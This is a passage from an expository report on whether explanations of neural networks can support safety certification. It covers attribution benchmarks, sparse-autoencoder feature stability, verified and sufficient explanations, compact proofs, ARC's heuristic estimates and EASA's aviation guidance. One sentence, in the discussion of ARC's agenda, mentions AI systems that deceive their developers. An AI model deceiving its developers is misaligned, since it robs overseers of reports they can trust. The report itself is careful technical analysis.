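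Another approach is to use models whose workings people already know. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs small, hand-built networks with artificial data. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test isolates one function of a program. In one, a feature cancels the effect of another, just as a normal temperature is less reassuring when a patient has taken a fever-reducing drug. In another, zero is a meaningful value, as it would be for a heart rate. The correct attribution is often known for these networks, so researchers can measure an explanation's error directly. Lee and colleagues also found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the explanation methods.

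Researchers can use such benchmarks to check explanation methods, much as a laboratory calibrates an instrument against a known length. The benchmarks can show that a method fails on a simple behaviour, but success on small networks is weaker evidence that the method will work on a runway detector with millions of weights, where many behaviours interact.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores with the effects measured when researchers changed the strength of each of 116 features inside a language model. SHAP's importance ranking correlated only weakly with the measured effects, at about 0.26 to 0.28. Its scores did not correlate significantly with the direction of the effects. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted direction better, at 0.41.

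Some newer methods report how uncertain their scores are. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) selects the altered copies that should be most informative for a LIME-style surrogate and gives each score a 90% credible interval. In examples from two financial datasets, its intervals were narrower than those of two earlier methods. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) separates features that remain important under a given level of uncertainty from those that don't, and compares the result with the results of retraining the model on resampled data.

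Error bars of this kind would help a certifier reject fragile claims, but they measure the uncertainty in a method's output, not whether that output is true of the model. For the person in a vest, more samples could narrow LIME's interval around 0.4 without moving it towards 0.2, the actual loss from removing the vest. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) provides guarantees for any attribution method, but these also concern stability rather than truth, and a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable even if the model relied on other parts of it.

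### Whether a network's features reappear

Mechanistic interpretability has a similar problem, since the dictionary of directions that Valentin and colleagues found in a landing system might not reappear in another run. Most evidence on whether such dictionaries reappear comes from language models and from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a similar dictionary.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of these dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its direction closely matched one in the other dictionary. Only 30% of 131,000 features were shared for the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a much smaller model. Across nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Many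 of the unshared features had sensible descriptions, so a reviewer could not have detected the problem by checking that each feature was easy to understand.

Later results are more encouraging in some settings. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, an older model, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict the next word. The unstable ones mattered much less, but together they occupied much the same region of the model's internal space in every run, so different dictionaries may be dividing the same region in different ways.

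How many features are stable depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, but almost none were stable when 256 could be active. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would be stable, so a manufacturer may not always need many runs to find the doubtful ones. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training procedure makes dictionaries from different runs more alike.

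A feature can reappear in every run even if the network doesn't use it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

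They then compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some parts at or near random values. On real language models, the restricted versions scored almost as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The landing-system dictionary used a different algorithm, so these figures don't carry over to it. But they do show that accounting for over 90% of the variation, as that dictionary did, doesn't establish that its directions are the ones the network uses.

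### Testing an explanation by intervening on the model

Defenders of mechanistic explanations reply that researchers can test these explanations directly. If an explanation identifies the part of a network that represents a runway's left edge, they can change that part and see whether the predicted corner moves as expected. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for language models, uses interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

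*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that a certifier could use. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. Training must also have prepared the model for the states these interventions produce, because its reaction to an unfamiliar, artificial state may be poor evidence of how it normally operates.

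Several explanations can pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks whose candidate explanations could all be listed. It found several circuits (parts of a network) that each reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and several incompatible algorithms that each matched the internal computations perfectly. A certifier may not care which of two explanations is right if they make the same predictions for every input that matters, but she has no basis for choosing between them if they differ on untested inputs.

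Circuits also depend on the examples that researchers use to find them. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used a new method to reduce the variation between circuits found from different batches of similar examples. But rephrasing a prompt still led to a different circuit, apparently because the model handled the new wording differently. A vision network might likewise use one circuit for runways in clear weather and another for runways in haze. An accurate explanation of the first circuit would then be misleading about the second. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) criticizes researchers for seldom reporting the uncertainty or stability of the circuits they find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked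 particularly well in the competition.

### What a certifier could reasonably demand

An explanation used only to look for faults needs little validation, because ordinary tests can show whether the suspected faults are real. Ribeiro and colleagues reported experiments in which people used LIME's explanations to choose between models and identify why a classifier should not be trusted.

A manufacturer who wants credit for the absence of a fault should have to make a claim specific enough to test. "The network looks at people" is too vague. The truck's manufacturer could instead claim that, in the aisles and the loading bay, removing a person's vest lowers the score by at most 0.25 and changing the colour of the floor alters it by at most 0.05. The certifier would agree to the interventions, the tolerances and the replacement for each removed feature before seeing any results.

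She could then test how often the explanation method gives false reassurance. The manufacturer might train 59 versions of the network that depend on a planted shortcut, such as floor colour, and apply the method to each. If it exposes the shortcut in all 59, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such shortcuts, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. If the initial risk of a shortcut is 20%, and 90% of sound networks produce a reassuring explanation, such an explanation would lower the risk to below 1.4%. The calculation applies only to shortcuts like the planted ones.

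The manufacturer could start with checks that take less work. It could apply the method to a network with random weights, repeat it with other baselines and random starting points, and report how much the explanation changes. Checks on a dictionary should include a comparison with a partly random dictionary, as in Korznikov and colleagues' study. After any retraining, the manufacturer would have to repeat the checks that concern the network itself.

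Finally, someone outside the development team should test the claim on the network that will go into the truck. If the claim about vests and floors holds for all of 299 randomly chosen images, the certifier can be 95% confident that it holds for at least 99% of images from the same conditions. That confidence comes from running the network, and she could have run the same test without the explanation if someone had thought of vests and floors.

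An explanation would add more if it also predicted the network's behaviour in conditions nobody had sampled, but 299 ordinary images can't show whether it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that even when researchers have found the circuit mainly responsible for a behaviour, components outside it may handle edge cases. An explanation could therefore pass every check in an ordinary warehouse and still omit the part of the network that matters when a person is crouching behind a pallet.

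## Whether an explanation can be turned into a proof

Even a true explanation may cover too few inputs to prove a safety claim. Most explanations describe one input, or how a network usually behaves, but a safety claim covers every input in a stated set, including rare ones such as a person crouching behind a pallet. To prove the claim from an explanation, someone has to show that the explanation holds for the whole set or calculate how far the network can depart from it.

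### One input and every input

The three-input network that served earlier to illustrate verifiers is small enough to show the difference. For inputs between 0 and 1, it computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + 0.2 ReLU(x₃).

At the point (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), the output is 0.9 and the gradient is (1, −1, 0.2). An engineer could report that raising x₁ raises the output and raising x₂ lowers it. At (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), the output is again 0.9, but the gradient is (−1, 1, 0.2), so both effects are reversed. The engineer's explanation is correct at the first point, but the gradient there doesn't show where the explanation stops applying.

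A better explanation starts from the fact that ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z| for every number z. Since x₃ is never negative, the network computes

y = |x₁ − x₂| + 0.2x₃.

The engineer can check this by confirming that the second unit's weights are the negatives of the first unit's and that both units count equally towards the output. Neither |x₁ − x₂| nor x₃ can exceed 1, so y never exceeds 1.2. A verifier can reach the same bound by splitting the problem into cases, but the engineer doesn't need to. The saving is trivial for one pair of units, and linear bounds also required no splitting. But a network with 150 such pairs, each comparing different inputs, could have 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of states, and the engineer would still only have to compare 150 pairs of units.

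The formula also gives the exact rate of rare outputs. For example, y exceeds 1.15 for one in 4,800 random inputs. Someone who could only run the network would need about 53,000 random tests to estimate that rate with a typical error of 30%.

Trained networks are rarely this neat. Suppose training had produced ReLU(1.01x₂ − 0.98x₁) as the second unit. The formula would then be wrong by at most 0.03, so y could not exceed 1.23. If the output is unsafe only above 1.5, the approximate explanation, together with this error bound, still proves that the network is safe.

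### Sufficient explanations

Researchers in formal explainability use verifiers to give guarantees for explanations of single outputs. Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and co-authors introduced the main idea to machine learning in 2019 under the name "abductive explanation". It is a sufficient explanation, meaning a set of input features whose values guarantee the output whatever the values of the other features.

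Suppose the small network sounds an alarm when y is above 0.5. At (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), the values of x₁ and x₂ together guarantee the alarm, because y is at least 0.8 for every x₃. Neither value is enough alone. If only x₁ is fixed at 0.9, then y is 0 when x₂ is 0.9 and x₃ is 0. Fixing only x₂ fails in the same way.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give the general definition. Let Ω(x) be the set of permitted variations of an input x, and let P be the property to guarantee, such as "the alarm sounds". A set of features E explains the output at x if

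for all x′ in Ω(x): if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in E, then f(x′) satisfies P.

The explanation is minimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee. It is minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

The explanation depends heavily on Ω, the permitted range of the inputs. When every input can range from 0 to 1, the explanation of the alarm is {x₁, x₂}. If each input can move by at most 0.25, x₂ can't rise above 0.35, so fixing x₁ alone is enough. Fixing x₂ alone is also enough. If each input can move by at most 0.1, the alarm always sounds, so the explanation is empty. All of these explanations are correct, so a manufacturer who reports a short one should also have to report the permitted range.

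To compute a sufficient explanation, a program fixes all the features at their original values and then releases them one at a time. After each release, a verifier checks whether the output can change. If the verifier proves that it can't, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program fixes the feature again and adds it to the explanation. In the example with a range of 0.25, the program can release x₁. When it also releases x₂, the verifier finds a counterexample at x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.35, so the program fixes x₂ again. It can then release x₃, which leaves {x₂} as the explanation. If it had started with x₂, it would have ended with {x₁}.

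The order matters more in larger problems. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) compares several orders on a small network that recognises traffic signs. The average explanation contained 737 features with one order and 352 with another. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

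Some popular methods look for sufficient explanations without a verifier, which is much faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) checked two of them, Anchors and SIS, and found that at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient.

### What verified explanations cost

Each release is a separate verification problem, and an image has hundreds of pixels to release. De Palma and colleagues reduce the work by trying to release pixels in batches, reusing case splits from earlier problems, and searching for counterexamples close to the last near miss. The table gives their results for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1.

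| ReLUs in the network (approx.) | Permitted change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image | Images averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds | 100 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds | 100 |
| 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes | 3 |

On the two larger networks, the verifier often reached its 60-second limit without an answer. Under the usual definition, a pixel left undecided is added to the explanation, even though it may be irrelevant. De Palma and colleagues list such pixels separately and let them keep varying, which makes later counterexamples easier to find. On the largest network, this gave an average of 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 undecided ones. With the usual definition, explanations for the same network took about four hours per digit and seven hours per small colour photograph, and the verifier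 found no counterexamples.

That network has 17.2 million parameters, and its developers trained it to be easy to verify. Even so, its explanations cover about 58% of the image, too much for a person to learn anything from. The pixels with counterexamples are more informative. In one image, they showed a recognisable way to change the digit into another.

Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, release many features at once. This is risky because two features that are each harmless to release alone can change the output together. Their method uses linear bounds to calculate the most each feature could contribute to such a change, then adds these amounts across the batch. At (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), y is 0.4 above the alarm threshold. When x₁ and x₂ can each move by 0.25, each could lower y by up to 0.25, and x₃ could lower it by up to 0.05. Releasing x₁ and x₃ together is safe because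 it lowers y by at most 0.30, but releasing x₁ and x₂ could lower it by 0.50, which would take it below the threshold.

The bounds are loose in larger networks, so the method may keep features it could have released, but its guarantee still holds. Boumazouza and colleagues report using the method to produce the first formal explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet (a common type of deep image classifier) on small colour photographs.

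A sufficient explanation is a proof about many inputs, but they are all variations of one image. Each explanation takes 74 minutes, so explaining 10,000 images would take one graphics processor about 17 months, and any new image would still need its own explanation.

Sufficient explanations could be more useful for proving that a network has a fault. Suppose the warehouse truck's network reports a person, and a verifier proves that the floor pixels are sufficient for that output, whatever values the other pixels take. The network would then still report a person in that scene after the person had left. If the person's pixels were sufficient instead, the network would detect that person, in that posture and position, on any floor. Neither result applies to other people, and current methods usually can't prove either for realistic images. On colour photographs, De Palma and colleagues let each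 pixel change by at most 16/255 of its range, which is far too little to remove a person.

Researchers have also begun to apply verifiers to explanations of a network's internal parts. In the small network, the first and third units reproduce the exact output when x₁ ≥ x₂, but not otherwise. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find such circuits and prove that they agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. On several vision models, these circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by standard methods. Such a proof would answer the worry that parts outside a circuit handle the edge cases, but only for edge cases inside the region.

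### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how a model behaves across all its inputs by first working out what it had learned. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try every one. The models differed only in their random seeds and were right 99.92% of the time on average.

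The researchers found that the models all solve the task in much the same way. A model divides its attention among the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. The largest number therefore gets most of the attention, and the model copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and the direct route that bypasses attention hardly matter.

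Gross and colleagues used this account to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Each proof consists of a mathematical argument that a program returns a valid lower bound for any model with this architecture, and a record of running that program on one model's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program uses the worst case.

This protects the result from false explanations. Suppose an engineer wrongly believed that the second unit of the three-input network did nothing. A proof of this type would have to let that unit take any value from 0 to 1, so it would give an upper bound of 2.2 instead of 1.2. A wrong explanation weakens the bound but doesn't make it false, and a certifier who checks the proof doesn't have to trust the explanation.

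| Proof | What it uses | Operations (approx.) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The model's division into separate routes, and the unimportance of order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on a theorem that one of these transformers is correct on a list if it is correct on certain simpler lists, each containing at most three different numbers. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. It groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group instead of checking each number.

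Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The shorter proofs used more of the explanation and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely, so the strength of the guarantee can measure an explanation's faithfulness. Unlike the tests that remove features, this measure doesn't require choosing replacements for them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism and cites two later papers that use it.

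The main obstacle is accumulated error. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a model's weight matrices at once, the error in each was small. But a proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine, and that worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became worthless. If the output of the small network passed through ten more layers, and each could double an error, the initial 0.03 could grow to about 31. In a real network many such errors may cancel out, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this, and therefore no basis for a short proof.

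Even for this simple task, the shortest useful proofs guaranteed only about 70% accuracy for models that were almost always right. Testing the models on random lists would give a far closer estimate of their accuracy. The models also had a single layer and lacked standard components of larger transformers. Gross and colleagues report that the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

### Estimates in place of proofs

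The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded from it that proof is the wrong goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the difficulty to that of proving that one in ten of the digits of π is a zero. Nobody has proved this, but anyone can estimate the proportion by treating the digits as random. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection, and produces a best estimate that later discoveries can change.

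In the three-input network, for example, the first and second units are each active for half of all random inputs. Without further information, a heuristic explanation would estimate that both are active at once a quarter of the time. Once someone notices that their weights are opposite, the estimate falls to zero.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out this approach in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) and hoped it might be easier than either interpretability or formal verification. ARC later applied it to one of the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Because the approach estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst case, its result was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

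ARC judges an explanation by how much it leaves to coincidence, measured in bits. Its example is a logic circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits, one for each possible input. Noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces the total to about 107 bits, since an OR gate usually outputs "true". The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the negation of the other half, and a statement or its negation must be true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. This explanation is also a proof, although ARC doesn't expect this to be possible in general.

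Certifiers might want such estimates for failures that are too rare to find by testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random tests. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures requires a reduction in testing on this scale.

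However, the saving depends on independence, which engineers have had reason to distrust since Knight and Leveson's experiment. A heuristic explanation assumes independence by default, so an undiscovered connection can make a dangerous event look much rarer than it is. ARC's answer is to search thoroughly for structure, but a certifier would then need evidence that the search was thorough enough.

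*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests another use, in a program that flags inputs on which a model does well for a different reason than usual. A runtime monitor based on this idea might reject an image if a landing system had located the runway from the mown grass beside it.

ARC now aims to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success for wide networks with random weights. The method tracks averages, variances and more complex statistics from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as N random tests, it could also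 estimate the probabilities of some events 100 times rarer than one in N to within 30%. ARC says its programs often take longer to run than random testing because it has not optimised them for the hardware.

Trained networks are much harder to analyze than networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One network, for lists of two numbers, has ten parameters. From its weights, ARC's researchers calculated that it makes an error about once in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. They could explain five of its 16 hidden units, but could not turn this into an adequate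 estimate of its accuracy.

Verifiers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have about 30 times as many parameters, without anyone having to understand the networks. The tasks differ, since ARC wants an accurate average over all inputs and a verifier checks one stated property. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that a guarantee is easier to get by understanding the network. AIcrowd, which hosts a contest with ARC on random networks, says comparable methods for trained networks are "remarkably hard" to produce.

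A certifier would have further objections. ARC does not expect people to be able to read these explanations, which may be as large as the network. It also does not require the estimating program to check that an explanation is true. In the version of the plan that ARC considers practical, the promised accuracy is an average over many training runs, but a certifier approving a particular network would want to know whether that network was an exception.

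*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether the explanations would cover the right things. An explanation of limited size has to leave out most of what doesn't affect a model's performance, but it must reliably include dangerous behaviour that doesn't affect performance. The post discusses AI systems that deceive their developers, but a landing system's reaction to a very rare kind of light would raise a similar problem. In a later comment, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that the organisation had much clearer answers in 2026.

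The plan also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. A researcher at ARC describes a pipeline that detects structure as a model acquires it during training, then combines that structure with a description of the relevant inputs to estimate a safety-related quantity. A random list of numbers can be described in one line, but nobody has a mathematical description of camera images of runways.

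### When an explanation can do the work of a proof

An explanation can replace a separate proof if it is exact, covers every input in the stated set, and has been checked against the network's weights. The formula |x₁ − x₂| + 0.2x₃ and the account of ARC's logic circuit both meet these conditions. A short rule list meets them automatically because the rules are the model. The formula shows that y never exceeds 1.2, but a certifier still has to decide whether 1.2 is safe.

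An explanation that is only nearly exact can still shorten a proof if someone can bound its error. The cubic proof for the largest-of-four task gave up less than five percentage points of accuracy and needed about four million times less computation than brute force. Engineers might also use a partial explanation to decide which cases a verifier should split first. A wrong explanation would slow the verifier but would not make its proof less reliable.

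A gradient or heatmap does neither, because it doesn't bound how the network behaves elsewhere. The dictionary that Valentin and colleagues found in their landing system is more detailed, but it doesn't provide such a bound either. A proof based on it would have to assume the worst about the style features and everything the dictionary leaves out. Even small errors in the runway corners matter for landing, so the guarantee would almost certainly be too weak to use.

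## What regulators and standards ask for

Manufacturers who apply for approval today have to satisfy an authority, even though researchers haven't settled how much an explanation can prove. In European aviation that authority is EASA, which describes in detail what it expects in a concept paper on machine learning. The second issue appeared in March 2024 (AIN, 2024). EASA warns that the paper is not definitive guidance and that following it doesn't guarantee approval. EASA can still apply the material to an individual aircraft project through a Certification Review Item, a document for issues the existing rules don't cover.

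### The systems EASA will consider

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, a system informs or advises, and a person makes every decision and carries it out. At Level 2, the system can also choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it acts on its own authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved at all. The second issue of EASA's guidance covers Levels 1 and 2, and only models that stop learning before they enter service.

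EASA also limits how much can depend on the model. Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware an assurance level from A to E, according to the worst consequence of its failure. Level A is for items that could cause a catastrophe, and level C is for those that could cause a failure classed as major. For networks trained on labelled examples, EASA will initially accept nothing above level C, because some of the hardest objectives have no agreed means of compliance at levels A and B. For models trained without labels, it will accept only level D.

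Under these limits, a manufacturer could apply for approval of the runway detector that Durand and colleagues studied, whose failure counts as major, but not for approval of a network at level A, however good its test results. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes give an item a lower level because an independent item backs it up, but EASA doesn't yet allow this inside a learned component.

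### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of conventional software as a V. They work down the left side from the requirements to the code, then up the right side from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. EASA draws the process for a learned component as a W, because the applicant has to build and verify it twice, once as a trained model and once as the code that runs on the aircraft. The main steps are as follows:

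1. The applicant writes the component's requirements and defines its ODD as a set of parameters with ranges, such as brightness, camera blur and weather. It also specifies the quality of the data it will need.
2. It collects and labels the data, then divides them into training, validation and test sets.
3. It chooses a type of model and trains it, using the validation set to compare versions.
4. It verifies the trained model on the test set. Besides measuring performance, it checks that sensor noise doesn't upset the output and tries adverse conditions such as snow and fog.
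5. It converts the model into code for the aircraft's processor.
6. It repeats the tests on this code and then tests the component together with its sensors.
7. It checks that the verification was complete, for example that the tests covered every pair of ODD parameters.

Covering every pair of ranges requires far fewer tests than covering every full combination. If an ODD has ten parameters and engineers divide each into five ranges, there are 1,125 pairs of ranges from different parameters but almost 9.8 million combinations of all ten. Tests that cover every pair would include snow at night, snow on a short runway and a short runway at night, but they might never include a short runway in snow at night.

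Traceability also takes a different form. EASA asks applicants to link each data set to its original sources and to show that they can reproduce every operation on the data. An inspector could then find out which images show snow-covered runways, but not which weights respond to snow.

The most mathematical objective asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate in service. One classical bound depends on the VC dimension d of a family of models, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For n training examples, EASA gives the bound as

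gap < √{[d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n},

which holds with probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose d is ten million and the manufacturer has 100 million training images. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.55, so a network that made no errors in training could still be wrong on more than half of its inputs in service. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 trillion images.

EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and points applicants to bounds that come from a large test set and don't depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, gives a margin of 0.01 with 18,445 test images. Applicants can therefore meet this objective, for now, with the kind of measurement that reliabilists recommend.

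Approval doesn't automatically extend to new conditions. If a manufacturer wants to use an approved model at another airport, EASA expects new data, training records and verification, and the objective on explanation methods applies again. If only the processor changes, the training evidence remains valid and the manufacturer repeats the implementation steps.

### Where formal methods come in

EASA names formal methods for two tasks in learning assurance, one of which is checking that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. The agency considers them promising for this task but notes that they currently seem limited to local evaluations. The proofs about photographs of pedestrians had the same limitation.

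It also suggests a more modest use of the same tools, in which an engineer has an optimisation program search for inputs that make the model fail, then adds those inputs to the training data. Used this way, a verifier is a very thorough way to find faults, and the absence of a proof doesn't count against the applicant.

The other task is checking that the conversion to aircraft code hasn't damaged the model. EASA is firmer here and expects that specific methods, such as formal ones, will be necessary. Valot and colleagues' helicopter experiment shows how far practice is from this, since they measured the differences between model and code only on test samples. EASA therefore expects proof most for the translation of the network and least for its ability to recognise a runway.

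### Who receives an explanation

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes two kinds by who needs the information.

| | Development and post-operational explainability | Operational explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | Developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators | People who use the system in their work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers |
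| What it provides | Detailed information about the model and its outputs | Information suited to the task and the time available |
| What it is for | Finding errors and bias, relating inputs to outputs, supporting certification and investigations | Anticipating what the system will do and judging whether its decisions are appropriate |

The need for operational explanations depends on how much authority the system has. At Level 1A, the lowest, EASA sees no need for explanations beyond what existing cockpit rules require. From Level 1B, where the system might recommend a diversion airport, the pilot needs enough information to judge the recommendation. At Level 3B, there is no user to receive an explanation.

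The timing of an explanation also matters. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation might only distract them, so it can come afterwards. EASA also asks applicants to ensure that users don't rely on the system so heavily that they stop overseeing it. Bansal and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is a danger when advice comes with a persuasive explanation.

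EASA's objectives for development explainability are less demanding than the definition suggests. Only three of the nine concern explaining the model. They require the applicant to list who needs explanations, describe what those people need, and identify and document methods that meet those needs. The other six deal with confidence estimates, monitoring and data recording, and an applicant could meet all six without anyone understanding how the network works.

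EASA's examples of explanation methods are saliency maps, local approximations and pictures of what individual filters in a network respond to. It calls them illustrative and sets no minimum for how faithful they must be. Under a separate objective for operational explanations, the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA suggests no means of compliance for this objective, though it does for most of the objectives around it. The experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone can measure explainability.

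### Explanations, verification and opaque models

EASA makes explanation depend on verification. It calls learning assurance a prerequisite for confidence in a system's behaviour and says explainability is impractical without that confidence. An explanation cannot replace verification under any of the objectives for learning assurance, explainability or risk mitigation.

An explanation can still support the applicant's case. EASA wants evidence that a network has no unintended behaviour, which tests alone can't establish, and notes that development explainability strengthens this evidence. EASA also lets applicants choose a simpler model over a slightly more accurate one if the simpler model meets the performance requirements, partly because simpler models are easier to explain.

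Valentin and colleagues read European guidance as calling for evidence of how a model represents a situation internally. EASA wants to open the black box "as much as practicable", but its objective on methods allows explanations of the whole model, individual outputs, or both. An applicant with only output-level explanations could therefore argue that it had met the objective.

When a model stays partly opaque, the applicant has to decide whether it has met enough of the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. If not, the applicant adds what EASA calls safety risk mitigation. A monitor can watch the component's output, disable the component when something is wrong and hand over to a conventional backup. The user may also be able to switch the component off. The need for mitigation grows with the system's authority and criticality, and good experience in service may reduce it.

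Suppose a neural network suggests radio frequencies to a pilot and nobody can explain some of its suggestions. Conventional software could compare each suggestion with the published list for the area and withhold any not on it. The manufacturer would have to include this check in its safety assessment and might have to show that it works independently of the network. The check wouldn't excuse a poor safety assessment or weak information security, because risk mitigation can make up only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability.

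EASA's guidance therefore lets a monitor make up for a missing explanation, but has no provision for a good explanation to make up for missing tests. On this point it is closer to the advocates of measurement and monitoring than to Vinuesa and colleagues.

### Rules still in preparation

EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. In November 2025 it published a draft for public comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes it as the first step of rulemaking task RMT.0742, covering assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal creates one framework for all aviation sectors and adjusts its requirements to a system's authority and its effect on safety.

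Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave the consultation period as three months, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments closed in March 2026. In September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses.

A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. As of September, it had not been published. The first proposal will have little effect without it, because the existing regulations for each area don't yet refer to the framework. EASA lists regulations it may amend, including those on pilot licensing, air traffic management, air taxis and aerodromes.

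EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. This version adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules). EASA (2026) calls it the final concept paper in its current programme. Symbolic AI may be easier to explain, but Level 3 systems will depend more on monitoring because the user may be absent.

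The details of how to comply will come largely from industry. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE is writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, which EUROCAE will call ED-324 and SAE will call ARP6983. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. Its worked examples and other supporting information are due in June 2027, as is a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

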